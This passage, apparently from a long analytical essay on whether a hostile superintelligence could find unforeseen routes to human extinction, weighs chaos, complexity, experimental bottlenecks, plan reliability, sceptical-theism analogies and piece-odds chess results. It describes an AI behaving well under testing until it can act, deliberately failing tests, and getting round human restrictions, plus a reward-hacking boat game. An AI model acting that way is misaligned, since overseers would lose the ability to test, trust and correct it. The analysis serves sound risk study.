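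An AI in hiding would have nothing like that access. One of the commenters points out that a controller loses control of a chaotic system when it loses contact with it, and that opponents who react quickly can cancel the controller's pushes with much less intelligence than it took to plan them. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2019) describes a controller that acts only when an extreme event is imminent, but even this controller has to keep monitoring the flow. Steering a system greatly reduces the AI's need for foresight, but it requires continuing access to that system.

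The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the broader objection that if chaos prevented planning, it would prevent people from planning too, and it plainly doesn't. To show that an AI could do little more than we can, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. The post seems to me right about who has the burden of proof, but that doesn't make the story about the tone of voice more plausible.

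### Searches too large to finish

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible trips, and with 20 there are about 60 million billion. Many other searches grow explosively too. If a search doubles in size with each item you add, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is roughly a million. The number of items it can handle grows with the logarithm of its speed, much as the time over which a chaotic system can be predicted grows with the logarithm of measurement precision.

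The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a runaway increase in machine intelligence. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern breaks the argument into premises and thinks each one is doubtful or false. As Gwern states it, most important tasks are this hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. The agent would therefore earn only slightly greater rewards, which would make little difference in the long run.

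The most practical reply to the argument that some problems are too hard to compute is that people rarely need the perfect answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible, although the largest such problem anyone had solved exactly had only 85,900 cities. Agents can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that sees badly can still get around if somebody puts barcodes on the floor, and a spy who can't break a code can steal the key. Gwern lists ways the National Security Agency obtained secrets without any mathematical breakthrough, such as intercepting computers in the post and tapping cables.

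Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. They wouldn't have to solve arbitrary hard problems.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* answers that complexity is still "a decent heuristic" for how hard a task is, especially if you ask how hard it is to approximate the answer in a typical case. How much an approximation is worth also varies. A tour that is 0.05% too long is still an excellent tour, but a password with one wrong character opens nothing. (A plan that came within 0.05% of killing everyone would leave about four million people alive. That would be a catastrophe beyond anything in history, but not extinction.)

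### Facts that thinking cannot supply

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on Kelly's blog The Technium, argues that no mind could work out how the human body ages just by reading and thinking about everything scientists have published. Someone would have to do experiments, and cells take days, months or years to give results. The essay also argues that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

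Simulation is of limited help. Kelly says that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that finding out whether the omission matters means testing the simulation against reality, which takes as long as the real process. An earlier essay, The Technium's *Thinkism*, applies this to a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours and has laboratories post it the parts for a tiny machine two days later. Kelly calls that a "confusion between intelligence and work", but accepts that AI would speed up science.

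Amodei, who expects very capable AI, largely agrees about these limits. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists the limiting factors as the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that AI's effect "will eventually be limited by non-intelligence factors". He still expects AI to speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

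MIRI's figure of two hundred years of progress a week is about 10,000 times the normal rate and a thousand times Amodei's minimum. Much of the gap is probably due to how long each expects an AI to spend waiting for results. A participant in the same discussion asks how Amodei can be confident that there is no way around most of the bottlenecks. Another, in a second copy of the thread, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, suggests that using humanlike robots instead of people could make experiments at least ten times faster. Robots would shorten delays caused by a shortage of workers, but not the time scientists spend waiting for cells to divide.

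Amodei does not think these limits make AI safe. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, says that the same level of AI raises "civilizational concerns". A tenfold speed-up is enough to bring a dangerous discovery forward by decades.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the classic argument that a mind could learn a lot from very little data. People receive a message from space at one bit per second. After five hours they notice that it has begun to repeat itself approximately. When they divide it into 32-bit groups, each group differs only slightly from its neighbour and from the group 512 places later, so everyone thinks it is a picture. Before the first day is over, they also find that fewer bits change in one direction than in the other, which they wouldn't expect of an ordinary picture.

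Yudkowsky's most famous claim in the story is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favoured hypothesis. titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, calls the passage "wrong, or at least misleading". In the comments under *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, one reader suggests that quantum theory more or less requires gravity to look like Einstein's version. titotal replies that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write down and is much easier to compute.

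A single frame of video contains far more than the 20 bits needed to pick one hypothesis out of a million, but only the bits on which the hypotheses disagree help to choose between them. Three frames give three positions of a moving object, and some curve of constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly, so three frames can't test whether the acceleration is constant. Near the Earth's surface, relativity's corrections to Newton are around one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. A brilliant mind might well think of relativity, but the video would give it no reason to prefer relativity to Newton.

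An AI looking for a hidden route could be in the same position, with a long list of designs that might work and no way to tell which do. But a real AI would start with far more than three frames, because it would have the results of published experiments. If the facts it needed were scattered among those results, it would only need to reason from them. Kelly's argument is strongest where nobody has yet done the decisive experiment.

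### Plans with many steps

A plan with 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, works only 36% of the time (0.95^20) if the steps are independent and a single failure ends the plan. A competent planner would retry a failed step. With one retry for each step, the chance that a step fails twice is 0.25%, and the plan works 95% of the time. If the AI can't repeat a failed step but can switch to another method that works 80% of the time, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the plan works 82% of the time.

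The AI can't retry after some failures, because they alert somebody or use up something it can't replace. Suppose a share f of failures are of this kind, and the AI keeps retrying after all the others. A step that works with probability p on each attempt then eventually succeeds with probability p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f).

| Share of failures that end the plan | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
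| None | 100% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 59% |
| All | 36% |

So the outcome depends heavily on whether the AI can fail without being noticed. The table also assumes that steps fail by chance. If a step fails because the AI is mistaken about how the world works, it will fail again when repeated.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence helps least with long-range strategy. Errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead, until a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They also think a scheming AI should be compared with people who have AI tools built for short tasks, rather than with unaided people.

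Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, heads of large companies 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the people who get these jobs aren't necessarily those who would do them best, since voters and boards look for other things as well. AI Impacts makes a similar point about charisma. It thinks Barak and Edelman show that an AI's advantage may be smaller than you would expect, but not that it is close to zero.

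A counterargument is that better planning could help long plans more than short ones. Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance that a 3-step plan succeeds from 86% to 97%, and that a 20-step plan succeeds from 36% to 82%. This gain is available if plans fail because of avoidable mistakes. A better planner gains little if they fail because the world is unpredictable, in which case Barak and Edelman are right. Real plans presumably fail for both reasons, and nobody has measured the proportions for anything like a takeover.

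Grace, who doubts several steps in the standard argument for AI risk, guesses that there is "a lot" of headroom above human performance, though she doesn't think this is obvious. She reckons forks are already about 95% as good as they could be, but there is probably plenty of room for improvement where thinking time is the bottleneck or where people use clumsy methods. If she is wrong, she imagines that AI could manage schemes only slightly more complicated than ours before uncertainty overwhelmed them, and that science would have a brief golden age before the easy discoveries ran out again.

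Grace also warns against comparing one clever mind with a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary intelligence, did not drastically shorten it. This point applies strongly to a single AI that is somewhat smarter than a person, but much less to MIRI's nation of fast-thinking scientists, which would itself be a society.

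Moreover, the outcome of a conflict depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. Gwern calculates that a chess program expected to score 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, because it can lose a game and still win the match. A modest edge can be decisive if the contest gives the stronger side enough chances to use it. But when both sides are already close to the best possible performance, neither can have much of an edge in ability, and the side with more resources has the advantage.

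### What a short route avoids

These limits affect whether an AI could find or carry out a route to extinction, not whether one exists. Limits on computation mainly affect discovery, because they restrict how many possibilities an AI can search. The need for experiment also mainly affects discovery, but it can hamper execution too if the AI has to run trials that take time and might attract attention. Chaos and the compounding risk of failure in long plans mainly affect execution, especially when a plan depends on particular people doing particular things months later.

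A short and simple route would avoid most of the limits on execution. A plan with three steps, each 95% likely to work, succeeds 86% of the time, even without retries. Chaos would hardly matter if the harm spread by itself, because an attacker who releases something contagious doesn't need to know who will infect whom. Nielsen's recipes for ruin are routes of this kind, since they are cheap and easy by definition.

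A short route to extinction can be hard to find, just as a password that takes a second to type may take centuries to guess. If a route depends on a fact that nobody has measured, the AI would have to do the experiment first, and if it depends on an enormous search, the AI would need a shortcut. Neither obstacle would remain if the necessary facts were already published and the search were manageable. Even then, a route that looks short on paper may be long in practice. Xing, for example, compares assembling a pathogen to building Lego without instructions.

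## Whether a plan nobody can describe can count as a reason for fear

When sceptics ask how a superintelligence could cause human extinction, proponents reply that it would think of things that people can't. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a very similar reply in defence of God.

### Reasons beyond our understanding

The problem of evil is that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no greater good, yet the world seems to contain a lot of it. The philosopher William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. No greater good seems to require the deer's suffering, so Rowe concludes that probably none does. Sceptical theists reject this inference. They argue that God would know far more than we do about what is good and what it depends on, so our failure to think of a reason is poor evidence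 that God has none.

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, finds the same argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some of Bostrom's critics had proposed keeping an AI in a closed test environment and releasing it only after it had repeatedly behaved well. Bostrom answers that an AI that knew people were testing it might behave well until they could no longer stop it, which he calls the "treacherous turn". It might also fail the harder tests on purpose to avoid alarming anyone. The critics reason from how the AI seems to how it is, as Rowe does with the deer, and Bostrom replies that a far more capable mind may have plans we can't see.

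Sceptical theism has an awkward consequence for someone who finds a child tied to a tree, bleeding and in agony. If the child's suffering might serve some greater good, for all they know, it is no longer obvious that they should call an ambulance. Danaher takes no side on whether theists can escape this problem, but he finds a similar one in Bostrom's position. If an AI could hide its abilities, then a dangerous one may already exist. Perhaps IBM's Watson, the program that won a television quiz show, is hiding its abilities and waiting to act.

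Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. The first is that suspecting Watson is absurd, so anyone whose principles require it should revise those principles. Engineers learn about machines by testing them, and so far this has worked reasonably well. Danaher compares Bostrom's doubts with David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically sound but which everyone rightly ignores in daily life. On this view, people could still worry about deceptive AI, but good behaviour in careful tests would again count as some evidence of safety.

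The second conclusion is that Bostrom isn't worried enough. If we should take such possibilities seriously, we should shut down all AI research now and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. An AI's intentions would also be harder to judge than God's. Theists believe that God made everything, so they can treat everything we observe as some evidence of God's intentions, but with an AI we would have only its behaviour in an artificial environment.

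Danaher's paper is about hidden intentions, but the analogy fits hidden methods even better. Once we grant that an AI is hostile, the question is whether it has a method, and it no longer matters whether its good behaviour is sincere. "We can see no way for software to kill everyone, so there probably isn't one" has the same form as Rowe's argument about the deer, which the philosopher Stephen Wykstra called a "noseeum" argument.

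Noseeum arguments work when you would expect to see the thing if it were there. If you look round a garage and see no elephant, there is no elephant, but seeing no fleas proves very little. Let p be the chance that a route to extinction exists, before anyone has looked for one, and let d be the chance that people who looked would find it if it did. If they look and find nothing, then

P(a route exists, given that people found none) = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

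Suppose p, the chance that a route exists, is 50%. If d, the chance that people would find an existing route, is 90%, their failure to find one lowers p to 9%. If d is 10%, the same failure lowers p only to 47%. Yudkowsky's air conditioner example is in effect an argument that d is low.

But the chance never rises above the 50% it started from. Pointing to the limits of human understanding can answer one objection to a fear, but it doesn't give a reason for the fear, just as sceptical theism gives nobody a reason to believe in God. The 50% needs separate support, such as the arguments about how much of the world people still don't understand.

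Danaher's reduction to absurdity has less force against the claim about hidden methods. That claim covers only systems that greatly outperform people, so it gives no reason to suspect Watson of knowing physics that people don't. His other conclusion carries over well. If a superintelligence could get round any safeguard by means we can't imagine, then no safeguard we design should reassure us much, and the only precaution left is not to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows.

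### Claims that nobody can test

Khlaaf demands falsifiable claims. Scientists require falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", she said in the story that Scripps News ran. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call Yudkowsky and Soares's method "more theology than science". They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems.

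Most of their essay is about what AIs want. They write that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. The example is a good reason not to assume hostility, but it doesn't show that a hostile colleague would fail, since cookies would be an effective way to poison an office. The demand for predictions about earlier systems is harder to dismiss, because it applies to methods as much as to motives.

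Sceptics have the advantage on falsifiability, because a single working route would refute their claim that none exists, while no number of failed plans would refute the opposite claim, since another plan might still work. This advantage comes from the logical form of the two claims and is little evidence of which is true. The claim that a program still contains a bug is unfalsifiable in the same way, yet most engineers would bet on it for any large program because of what they have seen happen with others.

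The claim about extinction is also hard to test for practical reasons. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. Without saying whether they believe it, they ask what a simplified model of the world would need to contain before we could learn anything from it about the usual argument for the hypothesis.

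Their rocket example illustrates the method. Alice aims a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't be used to test Bob's claim, however accurate it is in other ways. A useful model must include whatever the argument depends on, though it can be inaccurate in other respects.

A model of extinction by AI has to include a lot. It can't represent harm as a single action that the AI either takes or doesn't, because part of the argument is that concepts like harm are hard to specify. The AI must be able to take apart almost anything in the model, and some outcomes must represent human extinction. The AI also needs at least one way round the restrictions that people place on it, such as acting through other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or exploiting something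 about its world that its designers didn't know. Only the last of these has to involve a plan that people can't think of. Kovařík and colleagues cite a mild real example, a program that learned to exploit a boat-racing game by going in circles.

Each requirement makes the model more complicated. To prove anything, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategy in the model, which they can do for some versions of poker but not for anything like the real world. They could instead experiment with increasingly powerful AI, but that would be dangerous if the hypothesis were true. So Kovařík and colleagues conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to show whether the risk of extinction from AI is real.

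If so, the lack of scientific proof is weak evidence against the risk, because we would lack proof whether or not the risk was real. It is also no evidence for the risk. Kovařík and colleagues allow that the question might split into smaller problems that can be studied with simpler models. One of their examples, an artificial world that is partly hidden from its designer, suggests how. Researchers could give AIs of different abilities such a world and count how many get round the designer's restrictions. This would be a safe way to test discovery, although the researchers would have to choose which secrets to put in.

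### Unknown attacks and unknown defences

One objection is that a superintelligence that might discover unknown ways to destroy us might also discover unknown ways to protect us. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005), an essay about nanotechnology, treats this objection carefully. Hansson calls an argument that relies only on what could happen a "mere possibility argument". People can make an unlimited number of these arguments, because almost any action could set off a conflict that ends in war.

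Some warnings are good arguments even when nobody has any reason to think the danger is real. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. "Don't, it might be loaded" is excellent advice, even though nobody has any reason to think it is. It is less convincing to say that people should stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs round the body because the devices might be toxic. They might also cure diseases better than any existing treatment, whereas pulling the trigger has no real benefit.

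Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Insect-sized robots could carry out attacks, for example, but they could also gather intelligence that prevents wars. The test of alternative causes is whether the bad effect is just as plausible without the action. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any other useful technology.

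If the only argument against building any superintelligence is that it might find a way to kill us, the argument fails the first test, because it might also find a way to save us. But this objection is much weaker if we assume the AI is hostile. Even if the undiscovered facts are as useful for defence as for attack, a hostile AI would use the ones that help it attack and keep the others to itself. Defences would balance attacks only if people or friendlier AIs discovered the defences in time.

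The second test is whether people would find the same routes anyway. They might find some of them, as Bostrom's urn metaphor suggests. A superintelligence would still make a difference if it found those routes much sooner, as Nielsen expects, or found routes that people never would.

Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, adds three criteria for judging, after these tests, how serious a possibility is. It counts for more if it is novel, if its effects have no limits in space or time, and if it interferes with complex systems. A hostile superintelligence would score highly on all three. These criteria show how bad the outcome could be and how little experience we have of it, but they don't show that it is likely.

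A common reply to the symmetry objection is that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. This is close to MIRI's point that only one approach to takeover needs to work. The attacker has this advantage only if it can keep trying and the defender can't recover from a single failure. The advantage also shrinks when one defence works against many attacks, as when several routes share a requirement. People who can cut the power to a data centre, for example, don't need a separate defence against each plan that depends on it.

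Within a single attack, though, the defender often has the advantage. If one misplaced piece ruins a pathogen, as Xing says, the attacker has to get every step right, so the defender can stop the attack by spoiling any one of them.

To cause extinction, an attacker has to succeed everywhere, which reverses the saying that an attacker needs only one success. If 50 isolated groups of people were each large enough to repopulate the Earth and each had an independent 10% chance of surviving, the probability that at least one survived would be 99.5%. Their chances wouldn't be independent if the attack affected something everybody needs, such as the atmosphere, and then all 50 groups could die together. The saying suits a permanent takeover much better than extinction, since survivors on a remote island would prevent extinction but might do nothing to regain control of the future.

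### Small chances of enormous losses

A hidden route may be unlikely but still worth worrying about because so much is at stake. The classic warning against this kind of reasoning is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in a 2007 blog post. In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger tells the philosopher Blaise Pascal that he has magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger could and would use them to keep any promise. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return for Pascal's wallet, which holds money worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 happy days for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

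Something has clearly gone wrong, but it's hard to say what. You can't ignore all tiny probabilities, because any large probability is the sum of many tiny ones. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) give the example of a mugger who might be about to knock Pascal out. The chance that he does it in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but Pascal should obviously step back.

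Their solution is that Pascal may ignore the promise of happy days because equally unlikely possibilities cancel it out. For all he knows, some other magical stranger will give him the same reward for keeping his wallet. Nothing similar cancels the risk of a blow to the head, because stepping back makes a blow less likely. Their test is whether your choice changes the odds in a direction you can predict, which is close to Hansson's tests.

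*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the problem harder by removing the appeal to magic. Its mugger, who wants a free pint in a pub, appeals instead to plausible facts about the long-term future, which everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of affecting. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of these effects cancel out too. But the risk from a hostile superintelligence doesn't cancel out in the same way, because building one presumably makes extinction more likely, even if we can't say by how much.

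In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) gives a simpler reason why AI risk isn't a case of Pascal's mugging: the probabilities people claim for it are nowhere near tiny. The title means that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the species, Price suggests 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, based on the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation. Because wrongly dismissing the danger would do so much harm, he puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

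A precaution that does as much harm as 800 deaths is worth taking if it reduces the chance of eight billion deaths by more than 1 in 10 million. But showing that it would do so is hard when nobody can describe the plan, because people don't know, for example, which laboratory to guard. The possibility of such a plan is therefore mainly a reason for general precautions, such as not building the AI or making sure that people can shut it down.

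It takes little to justify investigating a claimed risk, but a high estimate of that risk needs evidence of its own. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is not tiny, but a mugger could also claim a 10% chance of having magical powers. Price accepts that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low estimate needs evidence too. Suppose a report says that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. Then

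P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

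Their assumption about flaws is, if anything, generous. They cite an estimate that one to ten papers in every thousand would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out what one form of lithium would do.

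Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, below two in a billion per year. But the analysis took about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that another collider would cause a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is nearly that reliable.

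Very few AI sceptics offer a calculation. The formula treats their claim that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone as a probability of zero if they are right. The table shows how several estimates change with two invented figures, a 90% chance that each argument is sound and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it isn't.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound | Overall chance |
|---|---|
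| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |

Doubt about the argument changes an estimate most when someone is nearly certain. It raises the sceptic's estimate of the risk from zero to 2%, and it raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 9% for someone who was 99% sure of doom. It barely changes an estimate of 10%. Ord and colleagues point out that the formula applies to confidence in either direction, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't use it against sceptics without applying it to their own confidence.

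The sceptic's overall chance depends heavily on the 20%, and nobody knows what that figure should be. If it were 0.1%, the overall chance would be only 0.01%. The other figure is also hard to judge, because an argument becomes more trustworthy when able critics have tried and failed to break it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that the sceptics' case has appeared mostly in the media and has had little rigorous academic treatment.

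Some critics thought the argument in *Probing the Improbable* would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for ending the world, and that the world seems just as likely to end if you don't drop it, so the two risks balance. This reply is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the formula to hidden routes, because nobody can describe a hidden route's mechanism.

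Svarc writes in *Defending Alignment* that nation-states pursue long-term goals and come into conflict with people, but that we wouldn't conclude they will destroy humanity unless somebody described a "concrete mechanism", such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of whoever controls them. He is discussing whether AIs would have goals that lead to destruction, but his demand for a mechanism also applies to how they would carry out that destruction.

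However, a mechanism can be general. Stockfish wins because it looks further ahead and judges positions better, and that explains its wins even if we can't say which moves it will play. There isn't even a general explanation of why dropping a pencil would be dangerous. A hidden route is therefore a stronger reason for fear than the pencil, but a much weaker one than a nuclear arsenal. How much stronger it is than the pencil depends on how well the explanation for chess applies elsewhere.

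### A record of surprises

The physicists found a good way to deal with dangers they couldn't list. Particles from space have struck the Moon and the stars throughout their history, often with much more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them. This argument covers even ways of destroying a planet that nobody has thought of, provided that collisions in a collider are similar enough to the natural ones. But Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to do the calculation if it had been destroyed. One collider had run for five years before they corrected this mistake.

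Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, because none has existed. But Ord and colleagues recommend checking an estimate of a huge disaster against the smaller, more common disasters that the same theory predicts. If more capable minds find routes that experts miss, then AIs well short of superintelligence should already be solving problems in ways that experts had overlooked or ruled out. If they rarely did, even in areas where they were much better than the experts, the case for hidden routes would be weaker. This test would largely meet the demand for predictions about earlier systems.

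Researchers could test how reliably experts' failure to find a method shows that none exists. They could collect problems where experts had looked hard for a method and found none, and count how often an AI later found one. If the AI found one in 30 cases out of 100, the experts' failure was misleading at least 30% of the time, and perhaps more often, since the AI may have missed some methods too.

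The count would have to include the AI's failures, which people seldom publish. The experts should record their opinions beforehand, because a surprising method tends to look obvious once somebody has explained it. A wider count of how often people are right to fear dangers they can't specify should include past warnings of doom that didn't come true.

The choice of problems matters even more. An AI looking for a proof has no opponent, can check each step and loses nothing by failing. A hostile AI would face people who react, would lack some of the facts, and would have to act through equipment it might not control. If an AI won in surprising ways under those conditions, that would be much stronger evidence than a surprising proof, especially if it started with fewer resources than its opponents. It would also help to know whether surprises become more common as the capability gap grows.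 If AIs slightly better than the experts surprised them in 5% of cases, and AIs far better did so in 40%, there would at least be a trend to extrapolate, although a superintelligence would be far outside the range of the data.

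## Game experiments on how far skill makes up for fewer resources

A chess program faces an opponent who reacts, and organisers can make it start without some of its pieces. Both players have ratings, so researchers can measure the gap in skill and the handicap on the same scale, which nobody can do for a war or a cyberattack.

### Putting a number on skill

Chess organisations rate players with the Elo system. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by some gap, the stronger player's average score per game should be

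expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With no gap, the formula gives 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives about 0.91 and a gap of 800 gives about 0.99, because every 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten.

titotal, who wrote *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, has a rating of about 1100. A chess master has about 2200, and the engine Stockfish 14 has an estimated 3549. By the formula, titotal has one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish, though the essay warns that the formula is crude for gaps this wide. The real chance is probably about that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

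You can measure a handicap in Elo points by finding an opponent who scores 50% against the handicapped player. If an engine rated 3600 scores 50% against a 2400 player when it starts without a rook, the missing rook offsets a rating gap of 1,200 points. With equal material, the 2400 player could expect to score about one point in a thousand games.

An extra piece is worth more to a better player. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, valued an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for an international master (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, because children lose pieces by mistake so often that one more hardly matters. An advantage in resources helps only people who know how to use it, which is a reason not to assume that humanity's armies and laboratories would help as much as their size suggests.

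### Chess engines that start with fewer pieces

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared people fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight hardly mattered, since the amateur can't expect to win. titotal's reply was to play Stockfish with its queen missing, and Stockfish won only one game in ten. Without two bishops it did about as well as titotal, but without a rook it won nearly every time. It took titotal about 50 games to get a single win.

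The winning method was to exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a side without its queen has 30 points of material against 39. If both sides then lose all their knights and bishops, the count is 18 against 27. This raises the human's advantage from 30% to 50% and leaves fewer pieces for setting traps. titotal concluded that some imbalance in resources will always be too large for any intelligence to overcome.

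That must be true in chess, since nobody wins with a bare king. But Stockfish was a poor guide to the limit, because its developers built it to play ordinary chess against very strong opponents. Others have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, to play people while starting with fewer pieces. According to a comment under the forum post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they trained it against networks that imitate human players. It avoids exchanges, which is the opposite of what titotal wanted from Stockfish. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

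Searching more positions could make the adapted engine worse. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes how earlier versions improved with more search up to a point, then began to play like ordinary engines. The commenter's explanation is that a deeper search found the perfect replies to the engine's best traps, which it then stopped setting, although a human might well have fallen for them. A new search method that dealt with this problem added about 150 points against people online.

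Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches at knight odds, meaning that Leela started without a knight. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara won 7 to 3 against a version that used a strong ordinary network. That December, a version with a network trained for handicaps beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, by 9.5 to 4.5. Under the Elo formula, these scores put the improvement from the handicap training at about 280 points, though 24 games are too few for a precise estimate.

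| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for the human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Navara, March 2024 | Blitz and rapid | 3–7 |
| A knight | Liang, December 2024 | Blitz and rapid | 9.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
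| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166, November 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| A queen, for one of the human's knights | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Xiong, whose international blitz rating is over 2700, was claiming a $300 prize for the first titled player to outscore the engine over at least 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters had already failed. Those who beat the engine in a game needed more than 70 moves on average, although they started from a position where most players would expect their opponent to resign.

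By December 2025, a person needed to be close to international master strength just to break even in blitz against Leela playing without its queen. titotal, rated more than a thousand points below that level, had easily beaten Stockfish at the same handicap. Anyone who had used titotal's games to judge how large an advantage was safe would have been badly wrong, even though the rules of chess hadn't changed and ordinary engines were already far stronger than any human when titotal played.

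### What time is worth

Most of these games were very fast. Christopher Whittington, who has programmed chess computers since 1980, complained in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz proves nothing because it is too easy to make silly mistakes. Kaufman replied that slow games would lower the engine's rating by several hundred points, but that recruiting people and detecting cheating would be harder.

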